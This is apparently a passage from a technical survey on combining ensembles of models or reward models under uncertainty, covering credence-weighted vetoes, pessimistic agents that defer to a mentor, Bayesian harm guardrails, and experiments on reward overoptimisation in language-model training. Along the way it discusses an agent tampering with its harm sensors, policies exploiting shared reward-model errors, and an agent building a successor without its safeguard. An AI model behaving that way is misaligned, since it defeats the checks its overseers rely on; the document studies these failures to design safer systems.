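The guarantee limits how many models' constraints a design may violate, but not by how much, so the optimiser can still exploit the constraints it is allowed to violate. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which one possible constraint in a million requires the quantity being minimised to be at least 1,000,000, and all the others allow it to be 0. The minimum is 1,000,000 if every constraint must be satisfied, but 0 if the tolerated probability of violation is slightly more than one in a million.

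After the search, the designer can test the chosen option on new, randomly drawn members. Because these members played no part in the choice, the simple limit applies again, without any assumption about convexity or the number of settings. If none of 100 new members objects, then at 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3 per cent of the population would object. If some do object and the designer uses their scores to resume the search, the next candidate must be tested on another new set.

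## How can a veto take account of how credible each member is?

A veto that counts members gives a far-fetched model as much weight as a well-supported one. If the designer can assign each member a credence, meaning the probability that it is the correct model, the veto can depend on those credences instead.

Suppose four models estimate the probability that an action will cause serious harm.

| Model | Credence | Probability of harm | Credence × harm |
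|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

Higher numbers are worse here, so a cautious rule depends on the highest estimates. The credence-weighted average is 0.07, the sum of the last column. If any member can veto, the result is the fourth model's 0.9, although that model has only a 2 per cent chance of being correct.

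Several rules fall between these two. The designer can add models from highest credence to lowest until they account for more than 95 per cent of the total credence, then use the highest estimate among them. The first two models account for 90 per cent and the third raises this to 98, so the result is 0.5. Alternatively, the designer can multiply each model's credence by its estimate of harm and use the estimate from the model with the largest product. This is the third model, so the result is again 0.5.

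A weighted version of the quantile rule adds up the credence of every model whose estimate of harm exceeds a set limit, and blocks the action if the total reaches a chosen level, such as 0.05. If the limit is 10 per cent, the third and fourth models exceed it, and their total credence of 0.10 is enough to block the action.

The average of 0.07 is within the 10 per cent limit, but averaging can also give a minority a veto if the limit is low enough. A group of models with joint credence p that all predict harm with probability h adds p·h to the average, so it can block an action alone if p·h exceeds the limit. The fourth model adds 0.018, so it can block the action alone if the limit is 1 per cent.

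### Planning for the worst credible model

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised reinforcement learning agent that plans for the worst case among its most credible models. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each with a prior credence, that predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far. It updates the credences by Bayes' rule after every step. It then ranks the models by credence and keeps the fewest top-ranked models whose total credence exceeds β. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it follows the policy for which this is highest.

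The parameter β sets the degree of pessimism. With the credences in the example, the agent would keep two models at β = 0.85, three at 0.95 and all four at 0.99.

An agent like this has little reason to explore, because an untried action usually turns out badly under at least one model on the list. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand over control for a step to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, with probabilities equal to their credences, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. It hands over if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

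Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. They don't show how quickly either happens. They also compare the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in an inescapable trap counts as successful by such a standard, since nobody could do better from there.

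Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Their agent uses no credences and asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen. Both its shortfall in reward and its number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps. This guarantee requires that what the agent learns in one situation also applies in similar ones, and it weakens as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation increases.

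### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's protection against traps comes from a separate theorem. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The theorem limits the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause E, as opposed to the mentor causing it. In a slightly simplified notation, this probability is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior credence of one particular "doom" model. The doom model makes the same predictions as the true world until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

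The proof has four steps:

- Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the doom model from the truth, so the ratio between their credences stays fixed.
- The truth generated the evidence, so its credence rarely falls far. The probability that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The same applies to the doom model, because the ratio is fixed.
- The models that the agent leaves off its list have a total credence below 1 − β. The doom model therefore stays on the list as long as its own credence is above 1 − β.
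- While the doom model is on the list, any policy that is about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a policy with a positive worst-case value or hands over to the mentor.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even be able to recognise it. But the theorem assumes that the true world is one of the agent's models, and that the agent considers every model a computer could run within certain time and memory limits. Detecting E must be easy enough for the doom model to fit within those limits. The true rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, so that real experience never looks like doom.

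The formula shows how much pessimism the guarantee requires. At β = 0.95, it gives no useful bound unless the doom model's prior credence is above 5 per cent. If that credence is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999, which comes close to giving every model a veto. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. This can raise the true model's credence a lot, and the doom model's credence rises in proportion.

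The agent is also cautious about good events, because any sufficiently simple novelty, including a beneficial one, has a doom model. Among familiar actions, though, the agent can improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only ½. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

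### A bound on the true probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar mathematics to a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an action if its probability of harm may be too high. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, equally compatible with the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A vote works if the majority agrees with that member about the danger. If that member may be in the minority, the committee must use the highest estimate from any member to be sure of not underestimating the danger. When some theories are more plausible than others, the committee can relax this rule by taking into account the credence of each theory.

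The simplest result covers independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the "cautious" theory, the one with the largest product of credence and harm. Write p and h for the credence and harm estimate of the cautious theory, and p* and h* for those of the true theory. By definition, p·h is at least p*·h*. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most credible, so p* is at least p. Together these give

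p*·h ≥ p·h ≥ p*·h*,

and dividing by p* shows that h is at least h*. The cautious theory therefore doesn't underestimate the true probability of harm. In the example with four models, this works if the first, second or third is correct. It fails if the fourth is correct, because the rule selects 0.5 and the true probability is 0.9.

The result doesn't establish how much data is enough. It also requires the true theory to have a positive prior credence and all theories to make different predictions about the data. To see why they must differ, suppose the true theory predicts harm with probability 0.9 and has a credence of 0.3. A false theory makes the same predictions about the data, but gives harm a probability of 0.5 and has a credence of 0.7. Multiplying each theory's credence by its probability of harm gives 0.27 and 0.35, so the rule selects the false theory, and no amount of data will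 correct this.

Reassuring evidence can also make the rule more cautious. If the third model's credence in the example fell from 0.08 to 0.03 and the first's rose from 0.60 to 0.65, the average would fall from 0.07 to about 0.05. But the third model's product would now be 0.015, less than the fourth's 0.018, so the rule would switch from the third model's estimate of 0.5 to the fourth's estimate of 0.9.

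An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a set of plausible theories. A theory belongs to the set if its credence, divided by the total credence of itself and all more credible theories, is at least q. In the example, these ratios are 1, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.02, so a cutoff of q = 0.05 keeps the first three models and gives a worst case of 0.5.

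They prove that if q is less than δ times the true theory's prior credence, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest estimate in the set is then never below the true probability of harm. Like Cohen and Hutter's proof, theirs relies on the fact that the true theory's credence rarely falls far below its prior.

Since the true theory is unknown, the designer has to assume a minimum for its prior credence. If the four models in the example each started with a credence of 0.25, 95 per cent confidence requires a q below 0.0125. This keeps the fourth model in the set, so the estimate is 0.9, as it would be if any member could veto. At 90 per cent confidence, q can be just under 0.025, which excludes the fourth model and lowers the estimate to 0.5. The guarantee is stricter than one might expect from the current credences, because it has to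 hold at every step and whichever theory is true.

A weaker bound, which doesn't require the set, is the largest product of credence and harm divided by δ times the prior. In the example, this is 0.04/0.0125 = 3.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The plausible set can also guard against tampering. Suppose harm means actual harm under one theory and whatever the sensors record as harm under another. Their predictions match as long as the sensors work, so evidence cannot distinguish them. With a small enough q, both theories are very likely to stay in the set. If interfering with the sensors is harmful under the first theory, a guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

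### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features that equal 1 for that arm. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from the rewards it receives. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards makes an explosion more likely. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

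The experiment used 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and several limits on the probability of harm. For comparison, one guardrail averaged over the theories and another used the true theory, which would not be available in practice. Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 0.1 per action, since 25 actions with that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

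The plausible-set guardrail's behavior depended strongly on q. When q was close to 1, it rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. When q was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as restrictive as the plausible set with a low q, although the experiment violated its assumptions of independent data and distinct theories.

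With a prior of 1/1,024 for the true list, 95 per cent confidence requires q to be below 0.00005. The theorem therefore guarantees this confidence only at values of q where the guardrail blocks nearly all actions. At higher values of q, the estimates were still at or above the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low when q was high.

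### Later work returns to averaging

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst case with an ordinary average that includes a very large possible loss. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L. Suppose that models with a total credence of p predict −L at every future step, while the others predict at most 1. The agent's expected value is then at most

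1 − (L + 1)·p.

The agent hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1). At L = 99, any group of models with a total credence of 2 per cent can therefore trigger this handover by predicting the worst outcome, whatever the other models predict.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a fixed constant. Adding ten bits to K makes this threshold about a thousand times larger. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one has no failure probability and doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. As the agent learns, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of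 steps.

The agent cannot be computed exactly, and like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same safeguard, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly proposes a guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all plausible interpretations of a safety rule. If the limit is low enough, the guardrail can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the average probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The comparison uses the difference in log-odds, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability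 of harm and the probability of no harm. If withholding an answer carried a 1 per cent risk and releasing it carried the 7 per cent from the example, the difference would be 2.0, or about a sevenfold increase in the odds.

This guardrail doesn't require searching for a cautious theory, but it comes without a guaranteed bound on the true probability of harm. The guarantees in the 2026 paper are relative to the system's credences, and the paper leaves open whether these reflect the real hazards. Many small increases in risk, each below the limit, can also add up to a large one, so the designer has to check the total risk separately.

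### Splitting a model and adding a far-fetched one

The number of models in an ensemble is partly arbitrary. A designer could replace the third model with eight trivially different copies, each with a credence of 0.01 and a harm estimate of 0.5. The danger would be the same, so a good rule should give the same result.

A different test is to add a fifth model that is certain of harm but has a credence of only 0.0001, and to scale down the other credences slightly so that the total stays at 1. This should have almost no effect.

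| Rule | Original result | Third model split into eight | Far-fetched model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by credence | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Veto by any member | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Highest estimate from a model with credence of at least 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Plausible set, q = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Most credible models covering 95% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Largest product of credence and harm | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
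| Weighted quantile, 5% of total credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted CVaR, worst 5% of credence | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The far-fetched model changes only the veto by any member, apart from effects too small to show in the table.

Splitting a model into copies affects every rule that depends on the credence of individual models. All eight copies fall below a fixed threshold of 0.05, so a warning with 8 per cent credence disappears. It also disappears with the plausible set. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, each copy is less credible than the fourth model, so the fourth moves up the list and the estimate rises to 0.9. The largest product also moves to the fourth model, but if the designer splits it into four copies too, the largest product is the 0.006 of the first two models, and the estimate falls to 0.02 or less.

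Cohen and Hutter's rule partly protects against losing a warning this way. The models it leaves out have a total credence below 1 − β, so a group with at least that much credence always keeps at least one member on the list, however finely the designer divides it. Bengio and colleagues' theorem for dependent data allows duplicate theories, but splitting the true theory into eight equal parts divides its prior by eight, so the designer needs a cutoff eight times smaller for the same guarantee.

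The average, the weighted quantile and weighted CVaR depend only on the total credence behind each estimate, so splitting a model into copies doesn't change them if the copies share the original model's credence. But many ensembles give each member the same weight, 1/N. In an ensemble of four, each model then has a weight of 25 per cent. If the designer adds three near-copies of one model and again weights all members equally, that model and its near-copies together have a weight of 4/7, or 57 per cent. To avoid this, the designer can first divide the credence among distinct hypotheses, and then divide each hypothesis's share among the models that represent it.

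### When the credences themselves are uncertain

All of these rules except the veto by any member rely on the credences, which can be badly wrong if the true model is missing from the ensemble. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one with a bias towards heads and the other with an equal bias towards tails. Suppose their probabilities of heads are 0.6 and 0.4. Each head then multiplies the ratio of the first theory's credence to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is typical, which favours one false theory by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 and gives it nearly all the credence. As the tossing continues, the theory with the higher credence changes infinitely often.

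*Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) presents a theory for people who cannot settle on a single probability distribution. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected utility over a set of possible distributions, then chooses the option for which it is highest.

The theory explains a pattern of choices described by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that the probability of black is below one third, and the second that it is above one third. Both choices make sense if the decision-maker considers every possible mix of black and yellow and compares the lowest chance of winning each bet, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3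 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

If the set contains each of the four models in the example, the rule is a veto by any member. But the set can also contain different assignments of credence to the models. Suppose the designer believes that the fourth model's credence is between 0 and 0.10, and that the others share the rest in their current proportions. The worst case is then a credence of 0.10, which gives a harm probability of 0.14. CVaR is also a rule of this kind, because it caps the adversary's weights.

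The main objection to maxmin is that the result depends heavily on the boundary of the set, and the theory includes no method for drawing it. A small shift in the boundary can add or remove the model that determines the decision. Cohen and Hutter's rule uses credences to draw the boundary but not to weight the models inside it. In the example, raising β from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9.

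Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed a more gradual form of caution in *A smooth model of decision making under ambiguity*. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values, weighting each model by its credence. If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks options by their credence-weighted average expected utility. If φ flattens as utility rises, bad results under one model count for more than equally good results under another.

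With φ(x) = −exp(−k·x), the rule is the soft minimum with credences in place of equal weights. For harm probabilities, it becomes

(1/k) · log(p₁·exp(k·h₁) + … + p_N·exp(k·h_N)),

where pᵢ and hᵢ are the credence and harm estimate of each model. In the example, the result is 0.09 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 5, 0.52 at k = 10 and 0.86 at k = 100. Splitting a model has no effect, because the copies' terms add up to the original term.

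The formula also shows how much power each model has. Since the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, the result is never below

hᵢ − (1/k) · log(1/pᵢ)

for any model. Each model therefore has a graded veto, in which the rule discounts its harm estimate by an amount that depends on its credence. At k = 10, the discount is 0.39 for the fourth model and 0.92 for a model with a credence of 0.0001. At k = 100, these discounts shrink to 0.04 and 0.09, so adding the far-fetched model that is certain of harm would raise the result from 0.86 to 0.91.

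The main objection to the smooth model is that it requires a precise credence for every model, and the designer lacks these in the cases that motivate maxmin. In the coin example, the less favoured theory can have a credence of about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷. At k = 10, its discount would be about 4, so it would have almost no influence even if it predicted certain harm, although its rival is equally wrong about the coin. If the designer trusts the credences, a critic can ask why the average isn't enough. Klibanoff and colleagues treat the additional caution as a preference, much like risk aversion, so the credences alone cannot determine k.

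## What have experiments comparing the rules found?

Most experiments that directly compare aggregation rules come from language-model training. They usually test the mean, the hard minimum and a penalty on disagreement, and their results conflict. In one 2023 study, the minimum prevented a failure that occurred with the mean, but in another it did slightly worse than the mean.

### A simulated test with noisy labels

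Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main tests each of the five ensemble members had 44 million. In one condition, Coste and colleagues gave 25 per cent of the training pairs the wrong label, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time.

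With these noisy labels, best-of-n sampling overoptimised when the ensemble used the mean, and the gold score rose and then fell as n grew towards 12,500. The score did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum or mean-minus-variance. With clean labels, it did not fall with any of the three rules. The ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

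Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and mean-minus-variance reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's performance.

The mean may have done worse because the policy trained on it moved towards responses that only some members overrated. During training on noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only by about 20 per cent under mean-minus-variance.

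Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth usually added little. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies instead of reward models, found no further gains beyond eight members. These ensembles are far smaller than those in SAC-N, which used hundreds of critics and could increase caution only by adding more.

Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well for mean-minus-variance, but they were far from those given by λ = 1/(2β), the formula Hahami and colleagues derived. For a KL coefficient β of 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 when they measured disagreement. Their success with this rule is therefore not evidence for the formula.

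### A test with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters on real human preferences. Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in their pretraining seed or only in their fine-tuning seed. The table covers the ensembles that differed in pretraining, which selected one response per prompt from 64 candidates for summarisation and 32 for dialogue. It gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the original policy.

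| Task and member size | Single model | Mean | Median | Mean-minus-deviation, λ = 1 | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 220M | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| Summarisation, 770M | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Summarisation, 3B | 85.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
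| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble beat the average single model, regardless of the rule. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior to the other rules overall. In five of the six rows, the mean ranked first among the rules and the minimum last. The gaps were small, with at most 2.4 percentage points between the mean and the minimum.

On the dialogue task, using the minimum cancelled the benefit of more varied members. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning scored 74.1, 77.6 and 80.5 per cent at the three sizes when combined with the mean. These scores equal or exceed the results for the minimum in the table.

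Eisenstein and colleagues report reinforcement learning results for the mean, median and mean-minus-deviation, but not the minimum. None of the three was consistently best, and none reliably prevented overoptimisation. With the smallest dialogue models and ensemble members that differed in pretraining, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the judge's score from 1.75 to 1.22 under the mean and from 1.70 to 0.64 under mean-minus-deviation.

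### Why the two studies disagree

One difference is how hard the optimiser searched, since a longer search gives the mean more chances to fail. Best-of-n sampling moves the policy by a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.4 for Coste and colleagues' 12,500 responses, 3.2 for 64 and 2.5 for 32. If the responses were equally good and a single scorer's errors were normal, as in the earlier calculation, the scorer would overrate the winner by an average of 3.9 standard deviations with 12,500 responses and 2.3 with 64.

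The size of the members' errors also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues report a table in which the minimum beats the mean only for the smallest summarisation models, which were also the least accurate on held-out data, at 65.8 per cent. They suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for these models. Coste and colleagues also found that cautious aggregation mattered most when labels were noisy.

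The minimum is also more cautious when an ensemble's members are less correlated. At the two larger sizes, its deficit was always wider for ensembles whose members had different pretraining. For the 3-billion-parameter summarisation models, the deficit was 1.7 points for these ensembles and 0.5 points for those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues' members all came from the same pretrained model, so their minimum was probably less cautious.

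Finally, the two studies used different judges. Coste and colleagues' gold model defined the true preferences, so it could expose any error in the ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was trained on the same preference data as the members and may have shared some of their errors. When they used a separate language model as the judge, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. Because the studies differ in all of these ways at once, we cannot tell from them which difference matters most.

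### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for features that became much more common during reinforcement learning. On the dialogue task, the share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of responses in the preference data. Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Policies trained on individual ensemble members changed in the same direction, so the ensemble offered little protection against these changes.

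A small shared error can cause a change this large. Suppose that 8 per cent of the original policy's answers contain lists and that answers with and without lists are equally good. If every member overrates the answers with lists by 0.12 points, then at this test's KL coefficient of 0.05, the factor exp(r/β) in the best policy raises their share to 50 per cent. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these features only under the mean, but no rule in this comparison can correct an error that is identical in every member.

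*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* contains the theorem mentioned earlier, that adding members to such an ensemble only brings the policy trained on their mean closer to the policy that suits their shared bias. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the members are drawn independently from one distribution of training runs.

The proof bounds the difference in true reward between two policies by

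C · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (typical distance between the two reward functions),

where the standard deviation and distance are measured on the original policy's responses. The constant C can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward that either function gives. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about five billion. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual convergence but doesn't show that five members, or even a thousand, are enough. It also doesn't cover the minimum, which moves towards the lowest plausible reward instead of the average one as the ensemble grows.

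A penalty on disagreement works only if the ensemble's members disagree more where their scores are wrong. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models. On summarisation, the ensemble's variance did not rise steadily as the gap between measured and gold reward widened. Increasing the ensemble to five members did not fix this.

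### Rubrics with up to 17 criteria

The most detailed recent comparison uses the other kind of ensemble, in which each member measures a different requirement. Montero and colleagues compared four rules on the medical rubrics from their corruption test, using language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The soft minimum used the same schedule, with k rising from 0.5 to 2, and the variance penalty used λ = 1.

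Each combination of rule and model size had five training runs of 300 steps, each with a different random seed. The model was tested every 50 steps on all 5,000 HealthBench questions. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across seeds, first for each run's best test and then for the end of training.

| Model size | Rule | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Mean | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.111 ± 0.036 |
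| 3B | Hard minimum | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.136 ± 0.012 |
| 3B | Mean-minus-variance | 0.172 ± 0.009 | 0.023 ± 0.025 |
| 3B | Soft minimum | 0.180 ± 0.005 | 0.154 ± 0.020 |
| 7B | Mean | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.022 ± 0.026 |
| 7B | Hard minimum | 0.190 ± 0.013 | 0.041 ± 0.070 |
| 7B | Mean-minus-variance | 0.215 ± 0.007 | 0.160 ± 0.035 |
| 7B | Soft minimum | 0.214 ± 0.010 | 0.152 ± 0.040 |
| 14B | Mean | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |
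| 14B | Hard minimum | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.157 ± 0.077 |
| 14B | Mean-minus-variance | 0.222 ± 0.018 | 0.153 ± 0.080 |
| 14B | Soft minimum | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

The rules differed mainly in how much performance the models lost late in training. At 3 billion parameters, all four rules reached nearly the same best score, and at 14 billion the best scores ranged from 0.207 to 0.254. By the end of training, the average score under the mean rule had fallen by 38 per cent at the smallest size and by 80 per cent or more at the other two. A cautious rule therefore helps less if the designer can test the model during training and keep the best version.

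With only five seeds, some of the differences could be due to chance. At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum's final lead of 0.175 over the mean is about four standard errors. Its lead of 0.060 over the hard minimum is about 1.5 standard errors, and its lead over mean-minus-variance is similarly uncertain. The soft minimum clearly beat the hard minimum only at 7 billion parameters, and clearly beat mean-minus-variance only at 3 billion.

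The collapse of mean-minus-variance at the smallest size is hard to explain. At λ = 1, a criterion gets a negative weight if its standardised score is more than 0.5 above the average across criteria. In the models trained with the mean, the measured standard deviation across criteria was about 0.6. If the scores were normally distributed, about a fifth of the criteria would have negative weights, and the policy would be rewarded for doing worse on them. But this standard deviation was nearly the same at all three sizes, so negative weights alone don't explain why the rule did well at 7 billion parameters.

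The mean also produced uneven models, which scored about three to four times higher on communication quality than on completeness. In a single illustrative run at 7 billion parameters, the soft minimum improved completeness, accuracy and context awareness, but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following.

Combining separate criteria was not always better than asking the judge for one overall score. When the judge gave each answer a single score, the final results were 0.072, 0.160 and 0.143 at the three model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the single-score result was slightly above that of the soft minimum.

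The differences were also smaller on other tasks. In a test of calling software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format, the mean and the soft minimum both scored 71.9 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the mean scored 80.7 per cent and the soft minimum 80.4 per cent. The soft minimum learned the required format faster. Tests on 198 difficult science questions, with one training run per rule, were too small to distinguish the rules.

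### How sensitive the soft minimum is to k

Montero and colleagues chose k from single training runs at 7 billion parameters. The table shows some of them.

| Sharpness k | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Infinite (hard minimum) | 0.191 | 0.000 |
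| Rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| Rising from 1 to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

The final scores show no regular pattern as k increases, and starting the rising schedule at 1 instead of 0.5 lowered the final score from 0.204 to zero. Some of this irregularity is probably due to chance, since final scores for the chosen schedule varied by about 0.04 between seeds.

Montero and colleagues chose the schedule by its final score on the same benchmark they used for the main comparison. This favours settings that scored well by chance. The chosen schedule ended at 0.152, averaged over five seeds. They chose λ for the variance penalty at the same model size. The results at 3 and 14 billion parameters are a fairer test because those runs used the settings from 7 billion unchanged.

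They also suggest a way to estimate the right scale for k early in training. For small k, the soft minimum subtracts about k/2 times the variance across criteria. Setting this equal to the average size of the lowest standardised score gives

k = 2 · (average size of the lowest score)/(average variance),

which was about 4.4 in their rubric runs. The chosen schedule stops at 2, well below this. Montero and colleagues present the formula as a rule of thumb that still needs testing with other numbers of criteria.

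Weighting the criteria by importance may work as well as a soft minimum. The rubrics label each criterion with a priority, such as essential or optional. When Montero and colleagues multiplied the standardised scores by these priorities and averaged them, a single run at 7 billion parameters ended at 0.213, compared with 0.204 for the best soft minimum. Combining the priorities with the soft minimum made it worse in the settings they tried.

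### Where combining rewards fails under every rule

The hard minimum gives a response the same score whether it fails one criterion or nine, which may contribute to its poor results on rubrics. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes how this affects a common training method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. If no response passes every criterion, the policy learns nothing from that prompt's rewards. Montero and colleagues partly avoid this by standardising scores before taking the hard minimum, so that failing a criterion most responses pass lowers the reward more than failing one most responses fail.

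The usual rules all fail on some conflicts between rewards. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on two rewards at once. When one reward was for correctness and the other for brevity, the sum, the minimum and several other rules all ended at 0.38 to 0.44 times the reference level of correctness. In a second pairing, the minimum kept 0.69 of the reference level with the smaller model but only 0.07 with the larger one. Even the smaller model did not do well on both rewards, since its second reward reached only 0.039 out of 1.

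Using several judges can also give worse results than using one. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains a language model together with the rubrics used to score it, combined five small judge models in five ways. The resulting policies averaged between 66.2 and 67.7 per cent across a set of benchmarks, compared with 69.3 per cent for the policy trained with a single judge. The best of the five rules penalised disagreement between judges.

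### The minimum in preference optimisation

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* applies the minimum without separate reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the change in a response's log-probability acts as its reward. The paper's method, PEPO, trains several policies, each on its own part of the data. After adjusting for each policy's zero point, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the policies assigns it.

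PEPO can sample from this combination by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on how far the lowest value any policy gives the response falls below that policy's own. This method is slower when the policies disagree, so the main experiments use a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then declined, while PEPO levelled off. With each method at its best point, PEPO's responses beat the original model's on 76.1 per cent of prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two other cautious methods scored 70.7 and 82.8 per cent respectively.

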